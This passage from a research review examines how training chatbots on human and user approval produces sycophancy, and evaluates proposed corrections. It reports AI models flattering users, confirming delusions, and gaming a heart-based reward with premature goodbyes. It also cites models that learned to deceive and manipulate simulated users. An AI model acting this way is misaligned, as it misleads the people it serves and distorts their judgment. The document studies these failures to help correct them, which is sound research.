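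Most evidence of such strain comes from related jobs. Reports on content moderation and safety labelling describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high workloads, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Workers who move between tasks might carry the effects into preference rating, or rating itself might expose them to prompts about abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and they make no claim about why any particular model behaves as it does. The direction of the shift is also uncertain. An exhausted rater might prefer the shorter answer, while one who has become harsher about all answers to the same degree would still prefer the same ones.

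They propose an audit but report no results. It would give models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure how early and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings and how soon they turn to advice. Their hypothesis predicts that warmth will be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas training that made a model warmer in general should make all its answers warmer. But deliberately training a chatbot to comfort distressed people would produce the same concentration, so the outputs alone can't identify the cause. The most direct prediction is that individual raters come to favour validation more as they see more disturbing material, and testing it requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

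Their proposed pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tülu 3, an open model. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not an effect of strain on human raters, because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used in Tülu 3's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk see a separate risk in using a model as the judge. If a model that has absorbed its raters' leaning judges comparisons for the next model, the leaning can spread to models that those raters never saw.

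## What training on approval has done to chatbots

People who judge a chatbot's answers can be lenient, for example by praising a weak answer for the effort, which makes weak answers look better than they are. They can also prefer answers that flatter them or take their side, which rewards the model for flattery.

### How users rate chatbots

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, not against another, so a user's general generosity doesn't cancel out. Users may also rarely respond. On Meta AI, users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer they like. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about one message in a thousand gets one.

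In some settings, negative feedback outnumbers positive. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment of messages that software developers sent to a chat assistant. About 7 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive, and most of the rest were neutral. In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, players sent more than two positive messages for every negative one. The developer count probably overstates how unhappy the developers were, because those whose code still fails have to write back to get it fixed, while satisfied ones can leave. Still, the complaints seem mostly genuine, since *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in conversations follows an answer that did not satisfy the user.

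The ratio of positive to negative feedback also depends on what people are using the chatbot for. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models already in public use, found that it differed significantly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model trained on this feedback can score well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes an answer good.

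None of this looks much like the kindness that trainers showed to robots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine being in a personal conflict and to read a reply to their account of it. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those who thought they were reading a person's advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who thought it came from an AI. By contrast, the students who played with the robot dog AIBO praised it more often than they praised their human partner.

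Some users may still be lenient. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions. The instructions for interpreting those reactions exclude thanks that are given for the effort rather than the result. The designers evidently expected such thanks, but the instruction doesn't show how common they are.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains on this kind of approval. They took a million answers from Meta AI and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Hearts are so rare that the researchers added extra examples of answers with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart. Under this labelling, a correct answer that nobody reacted to gets the same 0 as a useless one.

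They combined this reward with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on the judgments of hired raters. The weights for those two stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight for hearts was 0 in one version of the chatbot, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
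|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain amounts to about 28 more hearts for every 100,000 answers. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

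Users tended to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to say them too early. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

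Users may have given some of those hearts out of kindness, to thank the chatbot for the whole conversation. The reward model treated them as feedback on the last message, just as TAMER treats a press as feedback on the previous move even when the trainer meant it as guidance. But Han and colleagues found that users also gave hearts to encouraging messages and to factual answers they thought were correct. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely reward a refusal.

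*CharacterFlywheel* describes similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users often left no feedback on an early clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers higher than useful questions. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Comparing two replies at the same point in the conversation would have cancelled out that effect.

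Feedback can still teach a model something useful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that training on it improved scores on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model and, in the same week, published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

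OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

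The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases too, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

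A modest change in reward weights can reverse a model's incentives. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward makes up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it makes up two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

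The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI says such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The trial repeats the bias in the training data, and testing a reward model on more comparisons from the same raters has the same flaw.

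Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some users try versions early, and change how it used feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

It is unclear how much of the shift came from the thumbs data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher. He understood this to be the first time the company had used thumbs data as an extra reward, and he thought including it at all was risky. In its first account, OpenAI says more generally that it uses thumbs responses to teach its models, so earlier versions may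 have learned from them in some other way.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

Researchers had reason to expect this problem before the update. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Marcus Williams and colleagues later trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users, and to target the ones on whom this worked.

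Cheng and colleagues tested people's reactions in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

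Participants rated the endorsing replies higher in all three, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or between 9 and 15 per cent. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, the agreeable chatbot left people more convinced they were in the right (by 1.03 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49). When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the rest.

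The preference for the agreeable chatbot in the live conversations is modest compared with how much individual ratings varied. The reported margin of error implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59 per cent of the time. That is close to the 60–40 preference in the earlier example of how training amplifies agreement, but the comparison is rough because each participant rated one conversation and did not compare two answers.

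One of the experiments also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, and a friendlier tone did not make up for criticism. People were apparently responding to whose side the reply took.

The experiments had no neutral reply, because readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval. The results therefore can't show whether people reward flattery or punish criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides a useful comparison because it included a chatbot with no special instructions. The study randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Besides the ordinary model, one version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to be agreeable, either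 mildly or strongly.

People rated the accuracy-first version, which challenged them, lower than the ordinary one on respect (by 0.78 points out of five), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They did not rate either of the agreeable versions, which flattered them more, significantly higher than the ordinary one. However, the ordinary version was already fairly agreeable, and its average satisfaction score of 4.41 left little room for a higher rating.

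People may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of the way it disagreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The low ratings don't show that people knowingly chose wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's advice, and the four versions made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails.

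These participants judged conversations they had taken part in or imagined taking part in. A hired rater reading a stranger's question has less reason to feel criticised, so the preference may be weaker in ordinary RLHF data than in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Causes other than raters' preferences

A model can become sycophantic without anyone rating its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies, using no reward model or human preference data at this stage.

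On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.) The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

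Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the extra errors. The warm models did not become less capable in general. Four of the five kept their scores on a test of broad knowledge, and all of them performed about as well as before on school mathematics. Instructing an ordinary model to be warm also led to more errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

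One explanation is that people often soften the truth when they write kindly, so a model that learns this style also learns to soften the truth. Another is that earlier preference training had already taught these models to put harmony ahead of honesty, and warmth training brought this out. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation, because all five models had already been trained as assistants, as had GPT-4o, which wrote the warm replies.

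Raters' instructions are another possible cause. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. If a developer's guidelines ask for warmth, a rater who chooses the warmer answer is following them. *Position* (2026) argues that when labels reward affirmation, models confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. The model can't learn from a single vote for a supportive answer whether the rater liked the support or the endorsement.

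Yet guidelines may restrain flattery more than they encourage it. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy. As Meta gave more weight to users' hearts, the helpfulness scores based on hired raters' judgments fell, so their standards differed from what earned hearts. Neither case isolates the effect of the guidelines. That would require giving different guidelines to similar groups of raters and training the same model on each group's choices.

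Reward models also introduce errors of their own. Meta AI users gave heart reactions at the end of pleasant conversations, and the reward model learned to reward goodbyes instead of what had pleased the users. The chatbot then said goodbye in reply to greetings, which no user wanted. Better behaviour by users would not have prevented this, because the reactions were already sincere.

In the GPT-4o case, imitation of polite text is the least likely main cause, since people have always written politely and the model's behaviour changed within a single update. The new balance of rewards fits the timing better, and the experiments on people's ratings explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would push towards agreement. In ordinary chatbots, which have gone through many rounds of training, all these causes may contribute, but existing studies do not show how much each one matters.

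### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. But the researchers selected only posts with that verdict, so every error a model made would look like flattery.

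Naveed and Fain used a test that avoids this problem. It presents the same conflict twice, once from each side, and checks whether the model tells both people that they are in the right. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 25 per cent of 1,591 pairs when it had no special instructions. Their other results show how much a model's behaviour can vary with its instructions:

| Test of GPT-5.4-mini | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to agree strongly |
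|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with both people in a conflict | 19% | 25% | 63% |
| Agrees with the user's view on questions about language research (50% is neutral) | 55% | 72% | 90% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 9% |
| Correct on general knowledge, with no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% |

The scores in the last row are nearly identical, so the differences under pressure don't come from a lack of knowledge. The ordinary model also praised work more if the user claimed to like it. Excluding ties, its feedback on the same work was more positive with that claim than without it in 95 per cent of comparisons. The accuracy-first instruction reduced this to 65 per cent.

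These figures are recent, but they describe a single small model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. They can't show how the leading models compare or whether sycophancy has declined since 2025.

Tests like these use prompts designed to elicit flattery, so they don't show how often flattery misleads people in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, about 60 per cent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another Claude model judged whether each conversation could distort the user's view of reality. In severe cases, the chatbot confirmed delusions or gave fabricated information.

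The judge rated about one conversation in 1,300 as severe. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, such as repeatedly telling a user that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. The judge's ratings were usually close to human reviewers' ratings, though agreement is hard to establish for such rare cases.

The researchers also looked for conversations that could lead users to hand over their moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. They found a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

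## Corrections for preference-based fine-tuning

Developers can try to correct for raters' habits when collecting judgments, cleaning the data, fitting the reward model, or training the chatbot.

### Comparisons and rubrics

Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them removes any generosity that applies equally to both, but it can also change their verdicts. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, cites a 1971 study in which people chose one option but gave a higher score to the one they rejected. A developer who switches to comparisons is therefore measuring something somewhat different. Comparisons also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, which can lead an agent that gives heavy weight to future rewards to circle instead of finishing its task.

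A rubric replaces "which is better?" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is correct, complete or kind. This might let a sympathetic rater record her sympathy without changing her rating of the answer's accuracy, much as the motivation button did for Sophie's trainers. However, raters may read the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

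What raters know about the purpose of their work can also affect their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. This resembles how Sophie's players used rewards to give guidance, and neither comparisons nor rubrics prevent it.

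### Asking what is wrong

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Which answer is better depends on who is asking and why, and on how accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities trade off. Cheng argues that no number of comparisons can capture all this, so models learn rough signs of quality, such as agreement with the user. Errors are easier to identify. Calling Paris the capital of Germany, for example, is wrong whoever asks. Each prohibition rules out some answers without readmitting others, so a long enough list should leave mostly acceptable ones.

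The paper reports no new experiments and relies on results from other research. In one study, penalising a model's wrong solutions without rewarding its right ones matched two standard methods on mathematics tests. This can work because the model has already learned plausible alternatives in earlier training, and these become more likely as the wrong solutions become less likely.

In mathematics, though, a program can find errors more reliably than people, whose kindness can affect what they report. The most common type of trainer in Loftin and colleagues' studies rewarded right moves and mostly ignored wrong ones. A model that treats every unflagged answer as acceptable would make the same mistake that usually stopped SABL from learning the task with such trainers.

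Raters' reluctance to flag errors does more damage if it depends on how the answer sounds. Suppose 30 per cent of answers contain an error, whether or not they include an apology. Raters flag 80 per cent of the errors in plain answers but only 50 per cent of those in apologetic ones. If each flag deducts one point, plain answers lose 0.24 points on average and apologetic ones lose 0.15. Training would then favour apologies even though no rater had rewarded them directly.

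People may be less reluctant to criticise chatbots than robots. The software developers sent a chat assistant mostly neutral messages, but they still sent about seven negative messages for every positive one. A rater who has to answer "what is wrong?" also can't stay silent as easily as a trainer who can leave a button unpressed. But a rater who compares answers can reject one without criticising it. It is still unclear which format brings out more honest judgments.

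Prohibitions alone can't make a chatbot useful, since an empty answer breaks very few of them. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions for safety, accuracy and consistency. Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic because they have learned more about what not to say. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. This is evidence against Cheng's prediction, though size is only a rough measure of capability.

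### What raters compare

An algorithm that learns from clips of behaviour has to assume what people are comparing. The usual assumption is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes *regret* instead, which measures how much the agent's choices cost it compared with the best ones available. For a single step,

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

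V\*(s) is the return from state s if the agent always acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding up the regret of each step gives the regret of the clip, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

Suppose the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But each step away loses the agent two points, one for that step and one for the step back. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, compared with 0 for the first, and the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will choose the first.

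The researchers tested the regret and partial-return models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van crossing a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better and produced better driving. The partial-return model produced worse driving than random movement until the researchers added a second batch of comparisons, collected specifically to help it.

Regret resembles the feedback that COACH is designed for, but it compares an action with the best possible behaviour rather than the learner's usual behaviour, so it doesn't change as the learner improves. It assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks, and it has no term for how they feel about the learner.

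If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the learned "reward" is actually an advantage, measured against the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake would be harmless if the learned values were exact. The best action in every state would score 0 and all others less, so an agent could reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking the best action, whatever its discount factor. In simulations, agents learned faster from these scores than from the true reward, because each score already reflected an action's long-term effects.

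Errors in the learned values can bring back the endless loops, or make the agent rush towards any ending, good or bad. A myopic learner avoids both problems by taking the highest-scoring action at each step.

Developers of chatbots train the model to maximise the score of each reply without counting the scores of later replies. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained if the score is a reward. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already considered where the conversation is going. The training code is the same under both interpretations.

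### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people judge so that their choices fit the algorithm's assumption. They tried three methods, again using the delivery game.

In one experiment, researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. Around 40 people in each group made 35 to 50 comparisons. Seeing either number shifted people's choices significantly towards the preference model based on it, and the algorithm then learned good driving more often. But calculating these numbers requires the true reward, which developers don't have in practice.

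In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. With ten people per group, both kinds of training had a significant effect on choices. Training in regret also improved the driving, but training in partial return made it worse, even though the choices now fitted the algorithm's assumption better. The researchers attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. (Their conclusion says that all the training improved the learned rewards, which contradicts this result.)

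The researchers then tested whether the lessons carried over to a different game, involving a spaceship. Training in partial return still shifted people's choices, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating, so the lesson may have been too tiring. They also had less to gain, since untrained people already judged roughly by regret.

The simplest method was to reword the question. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes significantly affected choices, and the effect was small. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to promote a third model shifted people towards the regret model instead. Wording can evidently influence judgments,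 but designers can't always predict how.

These methods would matter most for agents that act over many steps, because partial return and regret make the same predictions for single responses. The experiments also did not involve a learner that anyone was likely to pity. Still, developers could easily try rewording the question for sympathetic raters. Asking "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" would leave raters less room for kindness, but the developer would also learn less about tone.

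### Giving suspect judgments less weight

A developer who can't change how raters judge could give less weight to judgments that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number b to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B)))

The number b stands for how rational the judgment is. (Horter and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) At b = 1 this is the ordinary model. As b falls towards 0, the choice becomes a coin toss that reveals nothing about the answers. Developers normally use the same b for every judgment, whereas Horter and colleagues calculate one for each:

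b = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. θ is the value of D at which b falls to one half, and k sets how sharply b falls around that point.

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With b = 1 for all of them, the fitted reward puts the biased answer 1.1 points ahead. Now suppose k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the language model gives D = 0.9 for the three biased choices and D = 0.1 for the correct one. Then b is 0.02 for each biased choice and 0.98 for the correct one, and the best fit puts the correct answer about 3.6 points ahead.

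Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that tend to provoke reasoning errors. In the best-known example, most people who read about Linda, a former student activist, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The original language model answered 42.4 per cent of 2,900 test questions correctly. Ordinary training on the biased judgments reduced this to less than 2 per cent, while training with the adjusted b raised it to 67.6 per cent. Scores on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

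The method worked only where the judging model could recognise the bias. Accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with ordinary training for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most one point higher for the four types on which the judge did little better than chance. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each type to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong, and they chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

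Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks being paternalistic. They say they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but much weaker for sympathy. A rater who chooses a comforting reply to a bereaved user may think the user needs comfort, and treating her choice as a bias would impose someone else's taste. The adjustment would be easier to justify where the kinder answer also contains a factual error, but a judging model that has itself learned to favour kind answers might miss the error.

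### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some judgments don't express a preference. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's routine greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no real opinion. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, so the score depended on what came to mind. Four looked like mistakes on the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

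The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. This is some evidence against Cheng's expectation that prohibitions are more stable than preferences.

Less consistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. (Their abstract says that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about half as much.)

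Such filtering can remove dissent as well as noise. The repeated greeting is plainly noise, and so is much of the difference between the reactor ratings, but excluding a rater entirely also removes their considered opinions. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who distinguishes between mild and serious requests can look unreliable. If lenient raters are more likely to make such distinctions, filtering removes one side of a real disagreement about what counts as harmful.

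Asking the removed raters to judge the same prompts again would help show whether their lenient verdicts reflect real disagreement. If they repeat those verdicts, the verdicts do and belong in the data; if they don't, removing them does less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting only the responses that reflect no opinion, and asking better questions when people form preferences on the spot. They found no personal characteristics that developers could use to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the reward model.

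Filtering out raters who answer repeated questions inconsistently would do little to correct for kindness, because a rater who always favours the apologetic answer would pass. Repeated questions might be more useful for detecting strain, because a rater whose preference for comforting answers grew after a week of disturbing material would contradict her earlier choices.

### Penalising agreement

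A developer can also correct the reward instead of the judgments. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They require that, for a prompt containing a false belief, the trained model agree with the user no more often than the starting model did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would produce.

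The solution subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of agreeing answers and m₀ is that of corrections. The penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). To return the odds to their starting value, λ must satisfy

e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, so λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

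If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and λ is 0. The correction is minimal because it shifts the split between agreeing and correcting answers without changing the relative probabilities within either group.

When raters favoured agreeable answers 60 to 40 in every pair, training at β = 5 raised their share from 30 to 76.5 per cent. Here m₁/m₀ is 7.6, so the penalty λ is ln(7.6)/5 = 0.41, and subtracting it from the reward for agreeable answers keeps their share at 30 per cent. The right penalty can depend on the optimisation pressure, β. In the example where a tenth of the agreeable answers endorsed something dangerous, λ is 0 at β = 0.05 but 0.38 at β = 5, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it.

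To use this method, a developer needs to know in advance which prompts contain false beliefs, because agreeing with a true one isn't sycophantic. A developer with that information could often reward the correct answer directly. The method also needs a program that reliably detects agreement, even when an answer endorses a belief only by mentioning some things and omitting others. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

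Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the proposed alternative is a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This holds average agreement at its starting level but lets agreement rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Neither version removes the sycophancy that the starting model had.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. Using the adjusted reward to select the best of several answers reduced sycophancy.

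The same formula could limit displays of distress by applying λ to distressed answers instead of agreeing ones. This might be easier, because a detector could look for the display in the text and the developer wouldn't need to know which beliefs were false.

### When one bias replaces another

The main objection to such penalties is that a model may respond by exploiting a different bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with answer length, because reward models often favour long answers. They trained a small Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for every word fragment, or token, in an answer. They used three penalty levels, including zero, and ran each four times:

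| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had succeeded. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

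Lamparth and colleagues explain that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and that reward models score confident answers highly. This explanation fits the results but doesn't account for all of them. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and the pressure to be brief may have reduced accuracy in other ways.

When retested, a published method for removing length bias from reward models reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, the correction made four leading reward models favour shorter ones, and three of these models were more strongly biased than before. Using one reward model's corrected scores to choose answers to mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

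Standard tests can miss a correction that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, because they score a fixed set of answers while the trained model writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can reliably distinguish such a correction from a successful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

In a review of 30 published corrections, none had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution, though that doesn't mean all 30 failed. Five led to worse answers in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the trained model's answers, but their effects on other traits weren't reported.

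The agreement penalty could also have side effects. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the writer were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. A penalty on agreement would therefore tend to produce longer answers, and a penalty on length might encourage endorsement. However, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the Llama experiment, so penalising one trait does not necessarily increase the other.

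Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is minimal, but this only partly answers the objection. The penalty preserves relative probabilities among the agreeing answers and among the corrections, but any trait that is more common in corrections will still become more common overall. If corrections are usually colder, for example, the model will become colder on average.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each bias correction, rather than abandoning corrections. The tests should use the trained model's own answers, include at least two different starting models, and measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They can't rule out that a correction has replaced one bias with another in a trait they don't measure, so a developer worried about sympathetic raters would also have to measure warmth and displays of distress.

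The evidence for Horter and colleagues' adjustment is also incomplete by this standard. They tested the trained model's truthfulness but not whether it had become wordier, more confident or more agreeable.

### What the corrections have been tested on

None of these studies tested a correction on raters' kindness or sympathy:

| Correction | Source of the judgments | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
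| Displaying numbers, training raters or rewording questions (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | People judging a van or spaceship on a grid | Fit with the algorithm's assumption, and the resulting behaviour |
| Adjusting the rationality of each judgment (Horter and colleagues) | Simulated raters | Reasoning errors such as the one about Linda |
| Removing inconsistent raters (Ghafouri and colleagues) | People rating harmful prompts | Changes in the majority verdict, with no model trained |
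| Penalising agreement (Papadatos and Freedman) | A reward model | Agreement with users |
| Penalising length (Lamparth and colleagues) | A reward model | Length, confidence, accuracy and sycophancy |

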